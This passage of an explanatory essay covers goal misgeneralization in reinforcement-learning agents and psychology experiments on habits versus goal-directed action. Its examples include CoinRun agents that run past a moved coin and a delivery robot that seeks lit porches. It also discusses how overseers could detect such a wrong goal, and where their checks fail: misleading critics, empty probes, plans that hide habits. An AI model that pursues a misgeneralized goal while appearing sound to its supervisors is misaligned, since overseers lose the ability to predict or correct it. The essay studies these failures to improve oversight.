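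An agent's own success can create the new conditions. In the monster gridworld of Shah and colleagues, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for contact with a monster, and a shield destroys one monster and is used up. The best policy collects shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields, so they collected fewer apples. They did not ignore apples completely, so their goal lay somewhere between the intended one and "always prefer shields". Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

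A supervisor could not have discovered this problem by watching the first 25 steps, however often she watched them. The agent would have seemed sensible, collecting shields because monsters were near.

All the agents in Langosco's experiments learned with PPO, and those in the monster gridworld and the CoinRun replication learned with V-MPO. Both methods are model-free, so the experiments show that model-free policies can learn wrong goals, but not whether planners do so more or less often.

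### A value function that points elsewhere

An overseer might hope to learn a model-free agent's goal from its value function. PPO trains a value function, called the critic, alongside the policy, and engineers can keep it. Langosco and colleagues examined their CoinRun agent's critic on 950 images. It gave high values near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. On these images, the critic's error matched the agent's behaviour.

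In a further test, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the agent had pursued what the critic valued, it would have stopped there or come back. Each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running right. An auditor relying on the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour, because the critic had learned to value the wall while the policy had learned to go right.

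The agent's internal state may not give early warning of a wrong goal either. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), PPO agents in CoinRun could ask a supervisor for help. Help always improved their performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a probe for the coin would find nothing, and the agent would have no basis for noticing that the coin had moved.

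A planner trained to predict future images would be more likely to represent the coin. That would help an overseer only if the planner's reward predictor also depended on the coin.

### Better forecasts for the wrong goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a planner to explain why skill and goals need separate attention. The planner predicts states with a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and rewards with a separate reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ). A better transition model should make the agent more competent in new conditions. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

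The robot that learned to take parcels to lit porches shows how this works. Say that a correct delivery is worth 10 to the company, a parcel left at the wrong house costs 5, and bringing it back costs nothing. The robot always heads for the nearest lit porch, which belongs to the right customer on 80% of trips. With a poor transition model it reaches the house it is heading for 60% of the time and otherwise gives up and comes home. With a good one it gets there 95% of the time:

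| | Poor transition model | Good transition model |
|---|---|---|
| Right house | 48% | 76% |
| Wrong house | 12% | 19% |
| Parcel comes back | 40% | 5% |
| Average value per trip | 4.2 | 6.65 |

The average value improves, so engineers would probably keep the new model, but the share of parcels left at the wrong house has risen by more than half. If the robot then moves to a district where customers leave their porches dark and their neighbours leave theirs lit, every completed trip ends at the wrong house. The average value there is −3 with the poor model and −4.75 with the good one. Better forecasts increase the number of wrong deliveries in both districts, but they reduce the total value only when the wrong goal and the right one conflict often enough, which in this example means on more than two-thirds of trips.

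The argument also applies to model-free policies. A model-free policy that gets better at climbing kerbs will also reach the wrong porch more often, and Ngo and colleagues extend their analysis to policies with no explicit reward model. But a planner's transition model can improve without any new information about the goal. According to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Dreamer 4's world model accurately predicts how objects interact in the game Minecraft and learns most of what it knows from videos without action labels. Watching videos of streets could make a delivery robot far better at getting around without teaching it which house to visit.

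### Questioning the reward model

Separate parts also help an overseer find a wrong goal. She can give an explicit reward model a state it wasn't trained on and read the score before the robot moves. Comparing the scores for a dark house with the right name on the door and a lit house with the wrong name would be enough to expose the porch problem.

Shah and colleagues give an example that illustrates such a check. An assistant learns a traveller's preferences from her past bookings. Her real preferences give −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night, but the assistant learns +1, −5 and +2. Both sets of weights explain her bookings, because she had always been able to choose a non-stop flight, and those flights happened to be at night. The two sets can be compared on a non-stop daytime flight costing 4 units and a non-stop night flight costing 8. Her real preferences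 score these flights −4 and −11, while the learned reward scores them 4 and 10. This one comparison shows that the assistant would book her the expensive night flight.

Overseers can also test a model-free policy by moving the coin and watching what happens. But if the agent fails to get the coin, it may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal and be unable to reach the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) had to rule out a lack of skill in its low-scoring policies. It measured how they played on levels where the intended goal and the suspected wrong goal call for the same behaviour, and how well they pursued the wrong goal on levels where the two differ. Querying a reward model separates goal from skill with less work, because the agent doesn't have to do anything.

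The answer is also more informative for a planner than for the PPO agent with its critic. PPO's critic helps train the policy but does not choose actions. PlaNet selects action sequences by adding up the rewards its model predicts, so a bias in the reward model directly biases its behaviour. MuZero falls in between, and an overseer would have to examine its value function and policy prior too.

It is hard for an overseer to know which states to ask about. If a reward model is wrong about 5% of the states in a new district, 60 randomly chosen questions have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it is wrong about one state in a thousand, the chance is only 6%, but a planner's search may lead directly to that state because of its high score. Asking about the states with the highest predicted reward, as ReQueST does, is a better use of the overseer's time. She still has to recognize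 that something is wrong, and Shah and colleagues point out that training always holds many features of the world fixed without anyone noticing.

### The comparison that is missing

No prominent published study appears to have directly tested whether planners or reactive policies are more likely to learn a wrong goal, although a lesser-known one may exist. The materials for such a test have been available for years. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero and a model-free counterpart on CoinRun, and on new levels MuZero scored 0.64 and the counterpart 0.58. But in the standard game the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that had learned only to go right could have earned either score.

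Researchers could train the same two agents with the coin at the end, move the coin, and count how often each agent runs past it. Comparing MuZero with its twin would show whether planning changes the goal an agent learns, and adding a version of MuZero that reconstructs the screen would show whether representing the coin is enough to prevent the failure. Before the test, the researchers could also use MuZero's reward predictor to score touching the coin in mid-level and arriving at an empty end wall. If both agents then ran past the coin equally often but the predictor had scored the empty wall higher, the planner would be no safer than its twin, though its mistake would be easier to catch in advance.

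## Experiments on habit in animals and people

Psychologists were the first to test whether behaviour adapts when a reward changes, and machine-learning researchers later borrowed the method for their local-change tests. The psychologists wanted to know whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food or only because it has pressed the lever many times before. In the second case, the pressing is a habit, a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

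### The outcome devaluation test

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The animal must know what the action leads to, and it must want that outcome at the moment it acts. Outcome devaluation checks both at once. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. It may also learn a second action that earns a different food.
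2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes one food unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea.
3. The rat returns to the lever, but pressing no longer delivers anything. Psychologists call this testing in extinction.
4. The experimenter compares how often the rat presses for the devalued food and for food it still wants.

The third step prevents new learning. If pellets still arrived, even a model-free learner would come to press less, because each pellet that now disgusts it would lower the stored value of pressing. When no pellets arrive, a rat can cut back on pressing for the devalued food in particular only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. The fourth step is needed because any rat presses less when it is full or when rewards stop coming.

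The delivery robot with the cancelled parcel faces the same test.

Dolan and Dayan also describe a test in which the food stays as attractive as before but becomes equally available whether or not the rat presses. A goal-directed rat then presses less, since pressing no longer gains it anything.

### Overtrained rats

Adams and Dickinson found that after moderate training, rats stopped pressing a lever for food that experimenters had paired with a toxin. In 1982, Adams reported that rats with much longer training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual explanation, that repetition shifts control from a goal-directed system to a habit system.

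Brain damage can remove either kind of control. In one of the experiments that Dolan and Dayan review, each rat learned to press two levers, in two different boxes and for two different rewards. It earned about 500 rewards from one lever and at most 50 from the other. Before the test, it had an hour to eat as much as it liked of one reward, and then 15 minutes with each lever. Two days later, the experimenters repeated the test with the other reward, so they could compare how much the rat used each lever when it was full of that lever's reward and when it was full of the other. Some of the rats had damage to one of two neighbouring regions of the prefrontal cortex:

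| Rats | Lever with little practice | Lever with much practice |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | Goal-directed | Habit |
| Damage to the infralimbic region | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Damage to the prelimbic region | Habit | Habit |

On average, the same healthy rats were goal-directed with one lever and habitual with the other, so a test result applies to a particular action rather than to the animal as a whole. An overseer would likewise have to test a robot on each of its tasks, because a planner with a strong policy prior for one route may still search freely on another.

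The levers differed in their reward schedules as well as in the amount of practice. In most sessions, the well-practised lever delivered food on an interval schedule, in which food becomes available after a certain time and pressing faster produces hardly any extra. The other lever delivered food according to the number of presses. Interval schedules themselves encourage habits, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from repetition alone.

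In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) report a similar division deeper in the brain. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules and then made some of them averse to it. Rats with and without brain damage cut their sucrose intake by similar amounts, which confirmed that the devaluation had worked. In the lever test, the undamaged rats kept pressing for the sucrose they now avoided. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum pressed less, while rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum did not. According to Dolan and Dayan, dorsomedial damage makes habits appear early.

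Yin and colleagues conclude that when the habit system fails, control reverts to the goal-directed system. That would mean a habit overrides an animal's knowledge of the outcome without erasing it. Damage present during training might also have changed what the rats learned, so evidence from healthy rats is useful. The review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes an experiment in which Bouton and colleagues trained rats until their lever pressing was a habit, then gave half of them a single unexpected session with a different kind of pellet. Devaluing the original pellet then made these rats press less, so they must still have known what the lever used to produce.

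Long practice doesn't always create a habit, even in rats. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Delamater reports training rats on a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. On an overall measure, both groups were equally goal-directed. A fast, fluent performance may look automatic to an observer but still depend on what the animal wants.

### Attempts to create habits in people

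Researchers have had much more trouble showing that practice turns human actions into habits. *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi et al., 2009) reported the first apparent success. Participants in a brain scanner pressed keys to earn two snacks, each signalled by its own abstract picture. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the test that followed, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group went on pressing.

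De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce such an effect. Based on the size of the original result, 16 people in total would have been enough to detect it again, but they used at least 24 in each group. People learned to avoid something unpleasant in two experiments and played a game with rewards in another. The other two repeated Tricomi and colleagues' task.

In the first experiment, students pressed a left or right foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist on that side. One group practised each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the student that it would receive no more shocks. They also switched off the shocks to the other wrist without saying so, the equivalent of withholding the rat's pellets. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the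 disconnected wrist.

Longer training did not strengthen habits in any of the five experiments. Thirty-three trials are few compared with the hundreds of rewards a rat earns, but that objection doesn't apply to the two experiments that copied the three-day task. Later, Pool and colleagues ran that task at several sites, and Gera and colleagues repeated it with a brain scanner, in case the stress of scanning had helped produce the habits. Neither team found an effect of training length.

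### Habits within a day, or snacks still worth earning

Pool and Gera's teams found it odd that most participants in both groups hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill. The teams suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that one day is enough and three days have no further effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They argue that habits formed so quickly would often form in unstable conditions, where they do harm. They also argue that three days of practice should leave a stronger habit than one, but this assumes that human habits strengthen with practice, which the failed replications put in doubt.

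Their other explanation, which is easier to test, is that many participants may still have wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it during the test and could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, for fear of being judged, and others may have pressed keys because they were bored. All of these people would have seemed to act from habit when they were actually pursuing a goal.

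To make the devaluation stronger, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. Participants pressed keys to collect gold bars and diamonds, which were worth the same amount. After training, participants read that, because of a crisis, one of the two would now cost them money. The analysis excluded 16 of the 123 people who finished because they had not learned which picture led to which reward. Of the remaining 107, 55 had trained for two blocks on one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days.

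Both groups sharply reduced their pressing for the devalued reward, and training length had no significant effect on the size of the reduction. This null result is weak evidence by itself, because a Bayesian comparison favoured the model without a training effect by a factor of only 1.6. But the data also leaned away from the usual prediction. A statistical classification put 77% of the long-training group in the more flexible category, compared with 56% of the short-training group. If one day of training had already produced habits at full strength, neither group should have been mostly flexible.

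The sorting relied on an index of how much each person's pressing changed:

index = (change in pressing for the valued reward) − (change in pressing for the devalued reward)

A person who presses three times a second for each reward in training, then keeps that rate for the valued reward and stops completely for the devalued one, has an index of 0 − (−3) = 3. If she presses for both as before, her index is 0. A person who starts at 0.3 presses a second for each reward and also stops completely for the devalued one has an index of only 0.3, close to that of a person with a perfect habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found such people in their data, sorted into the inflexible group although they did not press for the devalued reward at all after it was devalued.

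They then looked at how well the devaluation had worked on each person. In their own data, people who rated the devalued reward as less pleasant relative to the valued one also changed their behaviour more, with a rank correlation of 0.32. For the two older datasets, they measured the change in how pleasant people found the two snacks, and its correlation with behaviour was 0.20 in the data from Pool's team and 0.28 in the data from Gera's. These correlations are modest, and the team had not planned the analyses in advance, so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits. How hungry people felt did not predict their behaviour in either of the older datasets.

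Money and snacks differ in other ways, and the experiment had no comparison group that ate until full. Telling people about a loss might also make them think about their goals more than a full stomach does. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that tasks that reveal human habits also use instructions to devalue rewards.

Other experiments suggest that the strength of the devaluation matters. In an earlier study, stressed people kept responding for a food after eating their fill of it. When other researchers made the food taste bad instead, both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. Smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted still worked for cigarettes, knowing they would want them later.

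Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, studied responses triggered by symbols. Their 41 participants learned which symbol went with each invented currency and, separately, which button earned each currency. Seeing a symbol then made them press the button for the matching currency more often. After the experimenters announced that one currency was worthless, its symbol lost this effect.

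Participants might still have had the urge to press but suppressed it. Eder and colleagues expected this, and predicted more activity in a brain region involved in self-control when the worthless currency's symbol appeared. Activity there fell instead, which suggests that participants were using the currency's current value rather than suppressing an urge. But brain activity is indirect evidence, and participants had never practised pressing in the presence of the symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about habits built by long repetition.

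### Habits under time pressure

In most of these tests, people could respond at their own pace, which may give them time to overrule a habit. Hardwick and colleagues taught people four pairings of a signal and a response, with either one session or four days of practice. They then changed the correct response for two of the signals and controlled how long people had before responding, to prevent them from overruling the habit. People with more practice made more of the old responses, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

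This is strong evidence that practice leaves a tendency to repeat a response. The test differs slightly from outcome devaluation, because it changed the correct response rather than the value of the outcome. Luque and colleagues did change the value of outcomes, and found that people took longer to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value. Practice increased this delay, but again only under time pressure.

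Whether an experiment finds a habit also seems to depend on the kind of response it tests. Du and Haith found that choosing which movement to make becomes habitual more readily than starting to move. The snack task only requires people to stop pressing, so it may miss a habit that would show up if they had to make a different movement.

Time pressure does not always reveal an effect of practice. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022), people collected ice creams from passing vans and scooters, with 600 milliseconds to decide. Some ice creams earned points and others lost them. When the values later changed, people made more mistakes on the affected vehicles, collecting ice creams they no longer wanted or missing ones that had become valuable. In the first experiment, they had seen some vehicles three times as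 often as others. They said their responses to the more frequent vehicles felt more automatic, but they were no worse at changing those responses when the values changed.

Laboratory experiments therefore do show habits in people, but people's behaviour depends heavily on how much time they have. The same could be true of a planner if its engineers limit its search. With only a few simulations per decision, a robot that plans like MuZero would rely more on its policy prior. It might then respond correctly to a cancelled order at a quiet kerb but fail to do so in heavy traffic, where it has less time to search.

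### A signal that strengthens repetition

Researchers commonly treat habits as the biological version of model-free learning. In the pairing Dolan and Dayan describe, goal-directed action corresponds to planning with a model, and habit corresponds to using values stored from past rewards. An experiment on mice suggests that at least some habits work differently.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a left or right port for a reward, depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. They measured dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal, in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when a reward was better than expected, the usual pattern in reward learning. In the tail of the striatum, it followed the mouse's movements toward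 the side opposite the recorded half of the brain and barely responded to reward.

This second signal matched an action prediction error, the gap between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the team replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal. A bigger or smaller reward than expected made no significant difference.

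To test whether the signal affects learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made certain choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the side paired with the light. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice did not prefer places where the light had come on, so the release apparently wasn't working as a reward. Destroying the dopamine cells that supply this area slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached.

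The difference from model-free learning is clearest in the update rule. The model-free robot's update, α(r − V), depends on the reward r. A simplified rule for repetition is

H ← H + α(1 − H)

where H, between 0 and 1, is how strongly a situation predicts the action the agent has just taken. No reward appears in it. Suppose the robot's H for setting out is 0.9 and α is 0.1. Ten worthless trips, which would cut the model-free robot's stored value by about two-thirds, raise H to about 0.97. Every wasted trip makes the next one more likely, and only some other part of the robot can stop it.

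Such a rule could not learn a task alone. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, an agent with only this rule kept choosing left and right at random, because that was what it had done before. An agent that learned from reward could master the task, and adding the repetition rule made it learn faster once it was already choosing consistently. Actions first taken for reward thus become stable through being repeated. (How the brain decides which system to follow is a separate question.)

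The link between this signal and devaluation is still based on models. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that habits learned this way should persist after devaluation, but the mouse experiments mainly concern how the signal behaves and how it affects learning. The same brain area also responds to threats, and researchers do not yet know how the two functions are related.

If habits form through repetition alone, a standard devaluation test cannot distinguish them from model-free learning. Both kinds of agent would keep responding at first, because neither considers the current worth of outcomes before acting. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to let the agent experience the worthless outcome many times. A model-free agent would eventually stop responding, while an agent driven only by repetition would continue.

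Results on animal habits are therefore an uncertain guide to model-free policies in machines. Animal habits may be more like networks that learn by copying actions, such as Leela's chess network or the policy prior in MuZero. MuZero's prior learns to match the choices of its search, much as the mouse's repetition system comes to copy choices made for reward. The parallel is incomplete because MuZero's search can correct the prior in later training.

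### Running the test on a robot

Devaluation tests behaviour, so an overseer can use it without knowing a robot's internal design. For the delivery robot, she could cancel one order, leave a similar one in place, and compare how the robot handles each. She should switch off learning during the test so that the robot cannot learn from a wasted trip that the cancelled parcel is worthless.

If the robot sets out with the cancelled parcel anyway, the overseer first has to check that the cancellation worked. Yin and colleagues made the equivalent check in rats by measuring how much sucrose they consumed. With a planning robot, the overseer can read the reward predictor. If it still predicts a reward of 10 for the cancelled parcel, the robot may be planning correctly with old information, like a person who presses for a snack they still want. A model-free policy with no separate reward predictor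 can't be checked this way, so the same failure is harder to interpret. In this respect a planner is easier to test, provided its reward predictor controls its choices.

Even a successful cancellation may devalue something other than the robot's goal. A robot that has learned to seek lit porches will set out as usual whether or not the customer wants the parcel. The overseer could then tell the robot that the customer's porch is dark tonight. A robot planning to reach a lit porch should change its destination, while one acting from habit would take its usual route.

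## Experiments on how brains divide control between planning and habit

A devaluation test classifies an action as goal-directed or habitual, but a single choice can draw on both planning and habit. Arbitration is the process that determines how much each controls an action. Many artificial planners also combine the two, so experiments on people give some idea of what an overseer would miss by reading only such an agent's plan. Most of these experiments use versions of the same game.

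### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the game, which psychologists call the two-step task. Its 17 participants each played 201 times. A player first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its usual coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's usual screen 30% of the time. On the new screen, the player chooses between two more symbols and either wins money or doesn't. The 70% and 30% chances stay fixed, but each second-screen symbol's chance of winning drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

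Suppose the left symbol usually leads to a pink screen and the right symbol to a blue one. A player chooses left, lands on blue in a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner gives the credit to the choice that came before the win, so it becomes more likely to choose left again. A planner learns that the blue screen is worth reaching, so it becomes more likely to choose right. The two strategies make different predictions only after rare transitions:

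| Last round | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats first choice | Repeats first choice |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats first choice | Switches |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats first choice |

People showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect was larger after common transitions, as planning predicts. The model-free pattern was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the planning pattern in 10. People also tended to repeat their previous choice whether or not it had won, much like the reward-free repetition in the mouse experiments.

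Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum usually tracks the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. In the scans, the expected reward reflected a mixture of cached and planned values, whereas the standard view holds that it comes from cached values alone. Planned values had more influence on the signal in people whose choices showed more planning. The sample was small, and a scanner can't show that dopamine itself carries the planned values, but the result counts against the idea that planning and habit are two completely separate systems.

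Daw and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the planner helps to train the model-free system, which could then store the planner's recommended actions and carry them out later without planning. *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* reports another kind of cooperation, in which a person's model of the task influences which earlier action gets the credit for a reward.

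### A weighted mixture

Researchers usually describe the mixture with a simple rule, which Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, write out in full. The value of each first-stage option is

Q = w · Q(planned) + (1 − w) · Q(cached)

where w is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the person only plans, and at 0 the person uses only cached values. The median w among the players of Daw and colleagues was 0.39.

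To find an option's planned value, we multiply the chance of reaching each screen by the value of the best symbol there, then add the results. Suppose the best symbol is worth 0.8 on the pink screen and 0.2 on the blue one:

Q(planned, left) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Q(planned, right) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The plan favours left. But suppose the player's past wins and losses have produced cached values of 0.30 for left and 0.60 for right. The combined values are equal when w is about 0.56, and the player prefers right when w is lower. At a w of 0.39, the combined values are about 0.42 for left and 0.51 for right. Someone who read only the plan would predict the wrong choice, even though the plan is accurate.

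People don't always choose the option with the higher value, so the full model turns values into probabilities:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(left) − Q(right))))

A larger β makes choices less random. If we use the median β of about 5.2 from the 2011 experiment and ignore the tendency to repeat the last choice, the player chooses left 39% of the time. An observer who assumed that the plan alone determined the choice would expect 78%.

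The rule treats w as fixed for each person, which is probably too simple. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, analysed four datasets covering 553 people. They measured how much the two systems disagreed about the difference in value between the options. In the example above, left is ahead by 0.24 under the plan and behind by 0.30 under the cached values, so the disagreement is 0.54.

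Lei and Solway found that planning had less influence on people's choices as the values it computed diverged from the cached values behind habit. This held in all four datasets when both systems favoured the same option, and in three of the four when they favoured different ones. Lei and Solway had expected people to plan more, or rely less on cached values, when the systems favoured different options and disagreed strongly. If hybrid machines behaved the same way, a plan would be the poorest guide to action when plan and habit were furthest apart. However, the data could not rule out a simpler explanation, that planning weakens whenever the cached values strongly favour one option, regardless of the values computed by planning.

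### What might set the balance

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain uses either planning or habit, depending on which gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. A planner makes better use of limited experience, because one new observation can immediately change the values of all the actions that lead to it. A habit system relies on stored values, and it takes several trials for the same observation to change the values of earlier actions. But each step of a planner's search adds some error, for example because the planner examines only some of the branches, while looking up a stored value adds very little.

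An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce habits. Suppose that after long training, a cached value has a variance of 0.02. The planner's variance starts at 0.005 because of gaps in its experience, and each step of search adds 0.01. For an action one step from the reward, the planner's variance is 0.015, so the planner takes control. For an action two steps away, it is 0.025, so the cached value takes over. Early in training, when the cached value's variance might be 0.04, the planner controls both actions.

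In simulations by Daw, Niv and Dayan, this rule reproduced several findings about rats, including that overtrained rats press a lever out of habit. Entering the food tray, which comes after the lever press, stayed goal-directed. Lever pressing also stayed goal-directed when a rat had two actions that earned different foods, because it had less experience of each action, so the cached values remained uncertain. These results give the theory only moderate support, because it was designed to explain findings that were already known, and the evidence about the food tray was fairly weak. The theory suggests that the delivery robot would leave the depot out of habit and plan the last few metres to the door.

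Working out uncertainty in full could take so much computation that the brain would save little by using habits. In *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (2014), Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty tested a method that needs less computation, which tracks how reliable each system has recently been. The planner is rated less reliable when an action leads somewhere unexpected, and the model-free system when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. A robot that kept meeting closed streets would therefore rely more on habit, while one whose deliveries kept earning unexpected amounts would rely more on planning.

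A third possibility is that people weigh the effort of planning against the extra reward it brings. The original two-step task is a poor test of this idea because planning earns practically no extra reward in it, as Kool and colleagues found in simulations. The player's plan leads to the wrong screen 30% of the time, the symbols' chances of winning differ by only about 17 percentage points on average, and a single win or loss is weak evidence of how good a symbol is. Kool and colleagues designed a version in which planning earns more reward, partly by making each first choice always lead to the same screen and by awarding points instead of a simple win or loss. People planned more in this version without being told to.

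The two versions differ in several ways besides the benefit of planning. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison with 140 students. In each round, the student saw one of two pairs of spaceships. One ship in each pair always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. After finding treasure on the red planet, a planner raises the value of both ships that fly there, while a model-free learner raises the value only of the ship it took.

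For the first 125 rounds, one group saw the pair change 80% of the time, which made planning useful. The other group saw the same pair again 80% of the time, so repeating a successful choice worked nearly as well. Nobody told the students about this difference. Both groups then played another 125 rounds in which the pair changed half the time. In this second part, the students who had seen frequent changes planned more than the other group, by 0.4 standard deviations.

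How much people rely on planning rather than habit therefore depends partly on what they have learned about the value of planning. If the same were true of hybrid robots, two with identical designs could respond differently to the same test because they had trained in different districts.

### Evidence from the prefrontal cortex

Kim, Park and colleagues tested how difficulty affects the balance between planning and habit in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019). Their 24 participants made two choices in a row to collect coloured tokens, whose cash values changed from round to round. In some rounds, a choice had a 90% chance of leading to one screen and a 10% chance of leading to another. In others, the odds were even. The second screen offered either two or four options.

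People planned more with four options, although Kim and colleagues had expected them to plan less because there was more to work out. They fell back on model-free control only when the transitions were also unpredictable. The team based this conclusion on a comparison of 117 mathematical models of how people might combine the two systems. The best model clearly outperformed the others, though the comparison could only pick the best of the models included. A more direct measure, how often people made the best possible choice, also depended on both uncertainty and complexity.

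Brain scans of 22 of the participants replicated the main finding of Lee and colleagues. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, near the side of the front of the brain, tracked the reliability of both systems and most closely followed whichever was more reliable at the time. This signal was weaker when the task was more complex. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex carried a combined value like the Q in the weighted rule. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found activity overlapping the inferior lateral area Lee and colleagues had identified when people weighed their own experience against what they learned from others, so that area's role may not be limited to planning and habit.

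Scans show only that this activity accompanies arbitration. To test what the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex contributes, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues suppressed it with magnetic pulses for about 20 minutes (*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, 2013). Each of the 25 participants played the two-step task on three days, once after pulses to the right side of this region, once after pulses to the left, and once after pulses to a control site at the top of the head.

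Pulses to the right side reduced planning compared with the control site (p = 0.01) and did not significantly change model-free control. Pulses to the left side had no significant effect on average, but after them, people with poorer working memory relied less on planning. The difference between the right and left sides was not significant (p = 0.13), so the experiment supports a role for the right side in planning but doesn't show that it matters more than the left.

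The experiment also leaves open whether the pulses affected arbitration itself. Smittenaar and colleagues suggest that the pulses may have impaired the planner, which then lost influence because its predictions became less certain. The team also stimulated a different area from the one that tracks reliability in the scans. Similarly, if a hybrid robot started to act more from habit, its overseer might not know whether its search had become worse or the rule that combines search and habit had changed.

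### Habits as sequences of actions

The theories above assume that planning and habit compete over each action. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue instead that a habit is a sequence of actions that a goal-directed system starts as a unit. In their example, a person decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. The decision starts a "crossing the road" habit (walk to the crossing, look left, cross), and planning resumes on the other side.

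Such sequences could explain the apparently model-free choices in the two-step task. Suppose a player presses left and then right, passes through the rare screen, and wins. If she treats the two presses as a single sequence, she learns that "left, right" led to money, regardless of which screen appeared in between. When she repeats the sequence, her first press looks like the result of a cached value, although she chose the whole sequence for its expected outcome.

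The two explanations predict different second presses. Suppose a player wins, then repeats her first press but reaches the other screen. If she relies on cached values, her win gives her no reason to repeat the second press, because she learned its value on a different screen. She would tend to repeat it if she had learned the two presses as a sequence. Dezfouli and Balleine tested this with 15 people who each played 270 rounds. After a win, people who repeated the first press also tended to repeat the second, mainly when they responded within about 0.44 seconds, as if they had already decided. Models with action sequences also fit the choices better than models in which planning and habit compete at each step.

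These results show that sequences can account for habits in this task, but they don't rule out cached values. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, separated the two explanations by replacing wins and losses with scores from −5 to 5. In the original game, every win looks the same, so a player running a sequence can learn that it leads to money without remembering which screen she passed through. With many possible scores, it makes more sense to remember what each final choice is worth. In simulations, a planner that remembered those values and used sequences no longer looked model-free. But the 96 participants still showed the model-free pattern, along with signs of planning and action sequences, so people seem to use all three.

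If a plan works by starting fixed sequences, an overseer can see from it which sequence will begin but not whether the agent will react to a change partway through. A robot that treats crossing the road as one action may have a sensible plan to reach the customer and still roll off the kerb after the light has changed. Artificial planners that carry out many actions before planning again, such as the apple-eating agent of Rahtz and colleagues, have a similar weakness.

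### Planners that misunderstand the game

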